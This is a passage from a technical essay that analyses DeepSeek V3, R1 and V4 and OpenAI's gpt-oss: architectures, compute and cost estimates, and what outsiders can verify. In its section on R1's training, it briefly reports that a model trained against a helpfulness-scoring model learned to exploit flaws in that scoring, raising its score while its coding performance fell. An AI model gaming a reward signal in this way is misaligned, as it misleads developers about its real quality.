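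V3 was also the first very large open-weight model with a published account of training in 8-bit numbers, when most developers used 16-bit. Using 8 bits halves the memory for those numbers and, in theory, doubles the speed of multiplication, but an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and rounding errors can build up. DeepSeek gave every small group of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value would distort only its own group. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore transfers the running total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts stay at higher precision.

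DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters. After about a trillion training tokens, the loss was within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison on V3 itself, which would have meant paying for the full run twice.

### Checking the size and the compute

The published dimensions are enough to confirm V3's size. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers, so the routed experts contain

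58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

Epoch AI used this calculation to check the reported total of 671 billion parameters. The active parameters also add up to about the reported 37 billion. Nine experts in each of 58 layers have 23.0 billion parameters in total, the attention matrices have 11.4 billion, and the embedding and output matrices have 1.8 billion. Most of the rest are in the feed-forward parts of the first three layers.

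DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about ten times the training compute of GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues put the total at 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 250 billion per token. Their figure is higher because it includes the operations that compare tokens in attention.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, including 2.664 million for the main run. With 2,048 chips, the main run would have taken 54 days, in line with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI assumed a peak 8-bit speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵, which would put the chips at 23% of their peak. Zhao and colleagues later specified a faster version of the H800, with a peak of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the share was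 closer to 17%.

Both shares are low, which counts against the suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours. If the reported hours had been far too few for the work, the chips would have appeared to run implausibly close to their peak. Epoch AI thought it was harder to explain why training had taken so long, and identified the traffic between experts as a likely cause. Sending each token's vector to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, means moving about 10²⁰ bytes. This would take 11 days over the slower links, and sending the results back and running the backward pass would multiply that several times. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by doing arithmetic while data was in transit.

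Estimating V3's training compute from the hardware alone would have given a less accurate result. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *artemium's Shortform* assumed that the chips reached 40% of a peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together with the reported chip-hours, this gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times the estimate from parameters and tokens. Forty per cent was a reasonable guess for a dense model, but it was too high for V3 because of its mixture-of-experts design.

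These checks show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but not that they are true. Outsiders still have only DeepSeek's word for the token count. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and chip-hours and reported half of each, every calculation above would come out the same. V3's scores could raise the suspicion that DeepSeek did this, because V3 did better than Llama 3 70B, which took about twice the compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data, which seems more likely than underreporting. Epoch AI also considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this kind, and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

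The comparison with that larger Llama also shows that V3 needed less chip time because it used fewer parameters for each token. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much as V3. Willison's *DeepSeek V3* reports that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, also 11 times as many. The two developers therefore got almost the same amount of useful arithmetic from each chip-hour. The 8-bit arithmetic probably helped DeepSeek mainly by making up for the time its chips lost on communication.

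### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices each chip-hour at $2, an assumed rental rate:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated beside the table that this total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on the architecture, methods and data. In January 2025, as R1 drew public attention to DeepSeek, many people still compared the total with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

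The excluded costs were probably much larger. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history at well over $500 million and reports that latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. The excluded costs also cover failed experiments, abandoned designs and salaries. DeepSeek says V3's training run never had to restart from an earlier point, so the reported cost includes no repeated training. Press reports at the time credited DeepSeek with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, far more than the 2,048 it used for V3, though DeepSeek did not confirm them.

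Both numbers can be right because they cover different costs. A company that already had the design, data, software and staff could have trained V3 for about $5.6 million in rented chip time. Developing V3 from scratch would have cost far more. The lower figure is the better guide to what a rival might save by copying a published design, although the rival would still have to assemble the data and write much of the software.

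### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in January 2025 with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted DeepSeek's training cost for the sake of argument and praised its work on the KV cache and mixture of experts. But he rejected the comparison between that cost and the billions of dollars US companies had supposedly spent on similar models. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model, trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's".

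Amodei argued mainly from the trend in training costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He judged V3 to be a weaker model, and equated the difference to another factor of two in cost. On the existing trend, V3 should therefore have cost about one-eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier, and he concluded that it was "on-trend at best".

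Amodei's arithmetic is consistent with his figures. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. The weak point is the assumed factor of four per year, which Amodei called a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated a factor of about 1.7 per year from better algorithms, and at that rate V3 would have been on or ahead of the trend. He argued that progress had since accelerated and that the older estimate left out gains from hardware and more efficient use of it. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was writing to defend US limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders can check DeepSeek's side of the comparison much more thoroughly than Anthropic's.

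His remark is still one of the few public clues to the cost of a Claude model. If Anthropic paid $2 per chip-hour and got as much useful arithmetic per hour as DeepSeek, $20 million to $50 million would have bought about 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither assumption is certain, so this is only a rough estimate of the compute used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it gives no information about the model's architecture.

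### How DeepSeek trained R1

Amodei considered V3 the more important innovation and R1 largely a repetition of what OpenAI had done with its reasoning model o1. R1 attracted more attention, partly because it showed users its chain of reasoning, while o1 showed only the answer. DeepSeek quoted scores for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six.

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by taking V3 as it stood after the main training run and applying reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can check. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with another reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because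 they were difficult to check automatically.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares the model's answers with one another. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, training limits the effect of any one update and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.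 An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards, which uses memory and computing time.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's responses grew much longer and it went back to check its own steps more often, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the required format. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

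DeepSeek made R1 from V3 in four further stages:

1. It trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, based on R1-Zero's correct answers and edited by people and by V3.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards again, adding a reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of successful reasoning, combined them with 200,000 other examples, and trained V3 on the whole set.
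4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, in which other models scored answers for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek restricted those model-based scores to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. In an experiment with a model that scored helpfulness, the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is harder to do when a program checks the answers.

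DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models, all built on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. These became capable reasoners without any reinforcement learning of their own or any change to their architectures. Epoch AI suggests that this result explains why OpenAI might want to hide o1's reasoning, since a competitor could train on it.

DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin. Outsiders can estimate R1's running cost from its published architecture and compare it with the price. OpenAI has not published o1's architecture, so they cannot rule out that o1 was also much more expensive to run.

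### What DeepSeek withheld and what others have confirmed

The January 2025 paper on R1 was less detailed than the report on V3. It did not state how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step or how many answers the model wrote to each. To estimate the compute for the training that produced R1-Zero, Epoch AI took both numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. Its estimate was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million, and it warned that these borrowed numbers were the largest source of uncertainty.

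DeepSeek published the missing figures later that year in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at the same $2 rate. All of R1's additional training, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero was thus about five times too high.

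The revised paper also shows that the estimate was further off than the dollar figures suggest. With 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, the model wrote 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, about one-hundredth of the 524 million that Epoch AI had assumed. If the cost was only five times lower, the chips must have done far less useful arithmetic per hour than when training V3. The shortfall is a factor of about 20 at Epoch AI's assumed average of 4,000 tokens per answer, though longer answers would reduce it. The estimate therefore contained two large errors that partly cancelled out. Outside estimates for closed models rest on many more such assumptions, and the developer rarely publishes the correct figures afterwards.

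DeepSeek has not released the training data for either model. It described V3's text as mostly English and Chinese, with a larger share of mathematics and code than V2's. In the Nature supplement, it said that the text came from web pages and e-books, and that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such material in the last phase of V3's main training run. Some reports had accused it of training on the output of Western models, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the data.

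DeepSeek also did not release the code that processed the data and ran the training. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one contributor concluded that R1 therefore fails the initiative's definition of open-source AI. DeepSeek did release parts of its software, including its routines for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts.

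Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started *Open R1*, a project to rebuild what the release left out. It provides scripts for generating training data, training models and repeating DeepSeek's tests. Repeating the tests can confirm R1's scores, but not DeepSeek's account of the training. Reproducing the training is much harder, and Open R1's page describes the project as a work in progress.

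The best outside evidence that the training method works is its wide adoption. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" and suggested that it may have inspired almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models. Researchers would have abandoned the method if it had failed on their own models. Their success does not verify the chip-hours DeepSeek reported or show that following the published steps on V3 would produce a model as good as R1.

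## DeepSeek-V4: the architecture of a 2026 open-weight model

On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released preview versions of V4, the successor to V3, as two open-weight models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Both can process up to a million tokens at once, about eight times the limit of the previous model, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives the dimensions in the table below. The last row is an estimate from the rule 6 × active parameters × tokens.

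| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Hidden dimension | 7,168 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
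| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. V4-Flash took less than V3, although DeepSeek trained it on twice as many tokens.

V4 keeps V3's combination of many small experts and one shared expert, but it has experts in every layer, whereas V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks in its first three. In those three layers, V4 uses a fixed hash function to pick the experts from the token's identity alone, so the same token always goes to the same experts. DeepSeek also dropped the rule that limited each token to experts on four machines. The larger changes are in attention.

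### Sparse attention in V3.2

V4's attention builds on a method that DeepSeek first released in September 2025, in the experimental model V3.2-Exp, and described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). V3's latent attention shrinks the cache, but V3 still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. V3.2 adds a component, the lightning indexer, that uses little computation to select 2,048 earlier tokens. The model then applies full attention only to those.

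The indexer gives each earlier token a score:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here *k* is a short key for the earlier token, and the new token supplies several short queries *qⱼ* with weights *wⱼ*. DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. The company first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to match the model's existing attention pattern, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on.

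V3.2-Exp has the same architecture as V3.1-Terminus except for its sparse attention, and both went through the same later training, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of sparse attention. Their benchmark scores were similar, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

But the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each comparison takes little compute, but with a million earlier tokens, it makes a million comparisons in each of 61 layers for every token the model writes.

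### Two kinds of compression

V4 shortens the list before searching it. In a layer with compressed sparse attention (CSA), the model creates one entry of 512 numbers for every four tokens, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, the four in its own group and the four before them, with weights the model computes from the tokens themselves. The entry serves as both key and value for all the attention heads. The indexer scores every entry, and V4-Pro attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores, while V4-Flash attends to the top 512.

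In a layer with heavily compressed attention (HCA), the model pools every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to read them all without an indexer. V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers, and the two types alternate after the first two layers. An HCA layer covers the whole text but loses detail about individual tokens because each entry averages 128 of them, while a CSA layer can retrieve a particular passage in some detail if the indexer finds it.

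Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent tokens are usually the most relevant and a token can't read the pooled entry for its own group, which would include later tokens. Raschka points out that pooling complements latent attention, which still stores one entry per token.

DeepSeek tested V4-Pro on MRCR, which measures how well a model retrieves items from a long text. The model's scores were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, against 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The decline may come from the compression or from the difficulty of the task at that length.

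### Where the 10% and the 27% come from

According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's KV cache and 27% of its operations per token when the text is a million tokens long. Readers can derive both figures from the published dimensions.

For each token, every layer of V3.2 stores the same 576 numbers as V3 and an index key of 128:

61 × (576 + 128) = 42,944 numbers per token

A CSA layer in V4-Pro stores 512 numbers and an index key of 128 for every four tokens, and an HCA layer stores 512 numbers for every 128 tokens:

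30 × (512 + 128) / 4 + 31 × 512 / 128 = 4,924 numbers per token

This is 11.5% of V3.2's cache. At two bytes per number, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 90 gigabytes in V3.2 and 10 in V4-Pro. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, got the same sizes when they added support for V4.

Most of the remaining difference from 10% comes from numerical precision, because V4 stores its index keys in 4 bits. If both models store the 64 position-encoding numbers in 16 bits each and the rest of the main entry in 8, and V3.2 stores its index keys in 8, the ratio is 10.5%. V4-Pro's cache then takes about 4.9 kilobytes per token, while a version of V3 with eight key-value heads would need 250 kilobytes.

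Running a token through the weights takes two operations per active parameter. The indexer takes 2 × 64 × 128 operations per entry, for 64 queries of 128 numbers each. In V4-Pro, attention takes 2 × 128 × (512 + 512) operations for each entry it reads, because each of 128 heads compares the query with the entry and then adds the entry to the output. V3.2's entries are slightly longer.

| Billions of operations per token, at a million tokens | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
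|---|---|---|
| Weights | 74 | 98 |
| Indexer | 999 | 123 |
| Attention | 35 | 74 |
| Total | 1,108 | 295 |

V4-Pro's total number of operations is 27% of V3.2's. In V3.2, 90% of operations come from the indexer, which selects the entries that sparse attention uses. V4-Pro has an indexer in half as many layers, and each one scores a quarter as many entries, which reduces the indexers' operations by a factor of eight.

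The count assumes that V3.2's indexer has as many queries as V4's. It also weights all operations equally, while DeepSeek converts them to 8-bit equivalents. It gives 12% for V4-Flash, where DeepSeek reports 10%. Counting V4's 4-bit index operations as half and 16-bit attention operations as double gives 27% for V4-Pro and 10% for V4-Flash.

These savings apply only to very long texts. At 4,000 tokens, V3.2 and V4-Pro each need about 110 billion operations per token, because V4-Pro's additional active parameters offset any savings. At 100,000 tokens, V4-Pro needs about 60% as many operations as V3.2.

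V4's speed depends on more than the number of operations it performs. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes how SGLang, another open-source program, runs V4. On Nvidia B200 chips, V4 slowed only from 199 to 180 tokens per second as the text grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens, although V4-Pro's operations per token more than double over that range. This is probably because the chips spend most of their time reading weights from memory when a model writes for a single user.

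### Four streams between layers

An ordinary transformer adds the output of each attention or feed-forward part to its input, an arrangement called a residual connection. V4 replaces the single vector that runs through the model with four parallel vectors, or streams. If *X* stands for the four streams and *F* for an attention or feed-forward part, the update is

X_next = B X + C F(A X)

The coefficients in *A* combine the four streams into one input of normal width, and those in *C* distribute the output among the streams. The four-by-four matrix *B* mixes the streams with one another. The parts stay the same size, so the extra arithmetic is small.

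Other researchers had proposed this design in 2024 and called it hyper-connections. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025), a DeepSeek paper, found that *B* was responsible for most of the improvement but also made training unstable, because its effects multiply from layer to layer. V4-Pro has 122 attention and feed-forward parts, so amplifying the signal by 7% at each would amplify it about 3,800 times overall. In a test model with 27 billion parameters, the signal was amplified up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

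DeepSeek solved this by requiring that *B* have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the streams stays the same. The product of two such matrices is another of the same kind, so these properties hold at any depth. DeepSeek calls the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). The software makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. With four streams, mHC added 6.7% to training time.

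Twenty rounds of rescaling bring the sums only close to one. Within weeks, *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) proposed building *B* as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which makes the sums exactly one. With four streams there are 24 such matrices, one for each ordering of the streams. Yang and Gao report that their version performed at least as well and removed the remaining instability. DeepSeek still used the 20 rounds in V4.

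### The Muon optimiser

DeepSeek also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns each step's gradient into changes to the parameters. This is part of the training method, not the architecture. The usual optimiser, Adam, scales the change to each parameter separately. V4's optimiser, Muon, treats a whole weight matrix as a unit. It keeps a running total *M* of recent gradients, which has a singular value decomposition

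M = U Σ Vᵀ

where Σ lists the strengths of the matrix's independent directions. Muon brings all the strengths close to one, so the change is roughly *U Vᵀ* and a few strong directions can't dominate it.

Computing the decomposition at every training step would be slow, so Muon repeatedly multiplies *M* by itself in a way that changes only the strengths. In V4, each strength *s* becomes 3.4445*s* − 4.775*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵, eight times. This raises small values quickly, for example from 0.1 to 0.34 in one step. Two steps of 2*s* − 1.5*s*³ + 0.5*s*⁵ then bring the values close to one. The first turns 0.9 into 1.002.

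DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training, but V4's training was still unstable at times. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers. It limited those values to a fixed range and, after a jump, temporarily chose experts using slightly older parameters. It published both remedies but said it did not fully understand why they work.

### How much readers could foresee

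DeepSeek had published sparse attention seven months before V4, and Raschka dates the mHC paper to 31 December 2025, nearly four months before. Muon had been public since 2024. Before the release, the cloud company GMI Cloud based a forecast of V4 on DeepSeek's papers on V3.2, mHC and Engram, a method for looking up stored information in large tables. V4 included sparse attention and mHC, but Engram did not appear in a DeepSeek model until September.

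Those three papers did not describe token pooling, which accounts for most of V4's savings on long texts. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* had described a form of it in early 2025, so an attentive reader might have guessed that DeepSeek would use it again. The papers were a good guide to V4's components, but they did not give its size or number of training tokens.

### What the weights confirm

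Once DeepSeek released the weights, outsiders could check most of its description of the architecture. The published dimensions imply that V4-Pro's routed experts contain

61 × 384 × 3 × 3,072 × 7,168 ≈ 1.55 trillion parameters

and the same calculation gives 277 billion for V4-Flash. Both fit the stated totals. The compression rates are visible too, because each compression step uses a learned table with one row for every position in the group. Only CSA layers have an indexer, so anyone can count the layers of each type. Together these facts determine the number of values in the cache.

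The number of entries a CSA layer reads is harder to confirm. No matrix's size depends on it, so the weights would load with any value. The vLLM and LMSYS articles give 512 without distinguishing the two models. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives 1,024 for the larger model, as DeepSeek does. Readers need DeepSeek's configuration files and code, as well as the weights, to settle such a question.

LMSYS had working code on launch day because it had collaborated with DeepSeek, so its article is not an independent audit. But the code is public, and a model run with the wrong layer types would produce nonsense. LMSYS also trained V4-Flash further with reinforcement learning, and the model's scores rose steadily.

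### What readers have to take on trust

DeepSeek describes V4's training data only by category, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. As with V3, the compute estimates rely on DeepSeek's own report of the number of tokens.

Readers could check V3's compute against its reported chip-hours, but the main text of the V4 report gives neither chip-hours nor cost. If the chips did as much useful arithmetic per hour as they had for V3, V4-Pro's main training run would have taken about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. This is only a rough guess. DeepSeek returned to earlier points in the run after some jumps in loss, which it never had to do with V3, and it does not say how much training it repeated. The cost of failed experiments is also unknown.

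It is also unclear how much the new architecture improved V4's scores. After pretraining alone, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. But V4-Flash was also trained on more and newer data, with a different optimiser, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture, unlike the one between V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus.

Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks, but the scores depend heavily on the settings. On a mathematics competition from February 2026, V4-Pro scored 31.7% when it answered directly and 95.2% with its maximum reasoning effort. DeepSeek ran the programming tests in its own software, which allowed up to 500 steps per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, V4-Pro scored 67.9% on the original tasks and about 72% on a corrected subset. Nobody outside DeepSeek can repeat its internal coding test of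 30 tasks from its own engineers.

### Other open designs of 2026

Several other developers have adopted the same ideas. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses the same kind of indexer, and LMSYS adapted code written for GLM-5 when preparing to train V4. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) also builds on the lightning indexer and coordinates the search across layers. DeepSeek's engineers note that GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 benefited from a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

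The large open models have mostly converged on mixtures of experts and on the goal of shrinking the cache or reading it less often. Their attention designs still differ in how they reduce the computation and memory that long texts require. Raschka describes three other approaches from 2026: sharing keys and values between layers in Google's Gemma 4, compressed convolutional attention in ZAYA1, and attention budgeting in Laguna XS.2.

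Some of this convergence is copying. Any developer can read DeepSeek's papers and reuse its code, so the spread of the indexer shows that others found it useful but doesn't show that they reached the same design independently. DeepSeek also borrows from others, crediting a 2025 OpenAI publication for limiting extreme values in the expert layers and for a small change that lets an attention head give little weight to every token.

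### DeepSeek's releases after V4

According to DeepSeek's website for developers (DeepSeek, 2026), the company released the official version of V4-Pro on 13 August, an experimental V4-Flash with image input on 21 August, V4.1-Flash on 10 September, and an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that DeepSeek said the official V4-Pro was much better at agent tasks than the preview, so the preview's scores may understate what the official version can do.

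V4.1-Flash has a substantially new architecture. In the V4 report, DeepSeek called that model's design relatively complex and said it planned to simplify the design, add more lookup tables and accept other kinds of input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with all three changes. It has none of the HCA layers that V4 introduced less than five months earlier. The first two of its 40 layers read only recent tokens, and the other 38 use a simpler form of CSA. Groups of layers share one cache, which stores most of its numbers in 4 bits each. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses.

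The model also now has two active parameter counts. Most tokens in a prompt pass through only the lower 20 layers, which use 8 billion parameters, while each token the model generates passes through all 40 layers and uses 16 billion. Training requires predictions from the upper layers, so training compute depends on the larger figure. With 45 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

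Engram adds 196 billion parameters in lookup tables. The software converts each sequence of two, three or four tokens into positions in the tables and retrieves the vectors stored there, which takes little arithmetic. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters. That count excludes the Engram tables, which bring V4.1-Flash to 748 billion parameters, nearly half as many as V4-Pro.

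In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that three V5 model names had appeared in DeepSeek's public code. DeepSeek's list of releases, which runs to 13 November, does not include V5.

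## gpt-oss and whether open models resemble closed ones

Anyone who uses DeepSeek's papers as a guide to GPT or Claude assumes that closed labs build their models much as DeepSeek does. An open-weight release by a closed lab offers one way to test this assumption. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are text-only reasoning models.

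### The architecture of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts transformers. The table compares them with DeepSeek-V3 and with a Qwen3 model Alibaba released a few months earlier.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion | 30 billion | 671 billion |
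| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion | 3 billion | 37 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 | 48 | 61 |
| Hidden dimension | 2,880 | 2,880 | 2,048 | 7,168 |
| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Routed experts used per token | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,880 | 2,880 | 768 | 2,048 |

The dimensions account for the larger model's size. Its experts contain

36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 ≈ 114.7 billion parameters

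which matches the model card. OpenAI stores the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter. If the rest takes 16 bits each, the file comes to 65 gigabytes, small enough for a single 80-gigabyte chip.

Attention has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers each. Half of the layers read the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens, and the other half read only a window of 128 tokens. Only the 18 full layers need a cache that grows with the text:

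18 × 2 × 8 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token

That is 37 kilobytes at two bytes per number, about half of what the much larger V3 needs. Each head's softmax also has a learned term in its denominator, which lets the head give almost no weight to any token.

OpenAI disclosed much less about the training. It reported 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s for the larger model but described the data only as "trillions of tokens". Outsiders cannot work out the token count from the chip-hours. At half of peak speed, the chips would have done about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. By the rule 6 × active parameters × tokens, that would imply about 120 trillion tokens, eight times as many as for V3. Either the chips ran far below half speed or much of the time went to reinforcement learning. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, takes the reported chip-hours to include reinforcement learning.

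### How ordinary the design was

Raschka saw nothing new or unusual in gpt-oss at first glance. The smaller model has half as many layers as the comparable Qwen3 model but is wider. It also has fewer, larger experts, although other developers were moving towards many small ones. *gpt-oss*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, places both models within the trend towards very sparse mixtures of experts that DeepSeek had started. About 4.4% of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are active for each token, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 3.1% for Kimi K2.

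A few details of gpt-oss look like OpenAI's own design habits. It alternates full attention with windowed attention, as GPT-3 did. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also use windowed attention, but with windows of 4,096 and 1,024 tokens. The attention layers of gpt-oss include constant terms called biases, which most developers consider redundant and Raschka had not seen in use since GPT-2. The models also lack latent attention and shared experts, though DeepSeek had published both. OpenAI's engineers therefore probably started from the company's earlier designs rather than assembling gpt-oss from the best components in other developers' papers. This is weak evidence that gpt-oss resembles some of OpenAI's closed models.

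### Two explanations for an ordinary design

One explanation is that OpenAI builds its closed models in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the company trained the models with its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques", and that their post-training resembled that of the closed model o4-mini. But a lab can apply the same training methods to different architectures. OpenAI traced the alternating attention to GPT-3, but the only component it explicitly linked to its recent closed models was the tokenizer, which extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. The larger gpt-oss model scored close to o4-mini on reasoning tests, though models with different designs can get similar scores.

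The other explanation is that OpenAI released only what was already public. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote before the release that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that companies in this position try to "minimize the IP leak" while still releasing something useful. Neither statement comes from OpenAI. The article is also unreliable on the architecture, since it gives 12 active experts out of 64 and reports that OpenAI had not described the routing, whereas the model card gives four out of 128 and explains how the router picks them.

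The ordinary design of gpt-oss is only weak evidence that OpenAI's closed models are similar, because OpenAI would probably also release an ordinary model if it were hiding a different design. If someone considers the two explanations equally likely, and thinks the chance of an ordinary release is 95% under the first and 80% under the second, seeing gpt-oss should raise their confidence in similarity from 50% to about 54%. The closed models could also combine the same parts with a few unpublished ones.

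The sizes of the gpt-oss models are even weaker evidence about closed models, because OpenAI chose them to fit particular hardware. The larger model runs on one data-centre chip and the smaller one in 16 gigabytes of memory. A lab that serves its flagship model from racks of connected chips doesn't have to keep it that small.

The gpt-oss design is also dated. By February 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had replaced ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a component that keeps a fixed-size memory. Raschka notes that Alibaba had first offered this arrangement as an alternative to its main line of models. These open developers changed their designs within six months of gpt-oss's release, so OpenAI may have done so too.

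### Other evidence about closed designs

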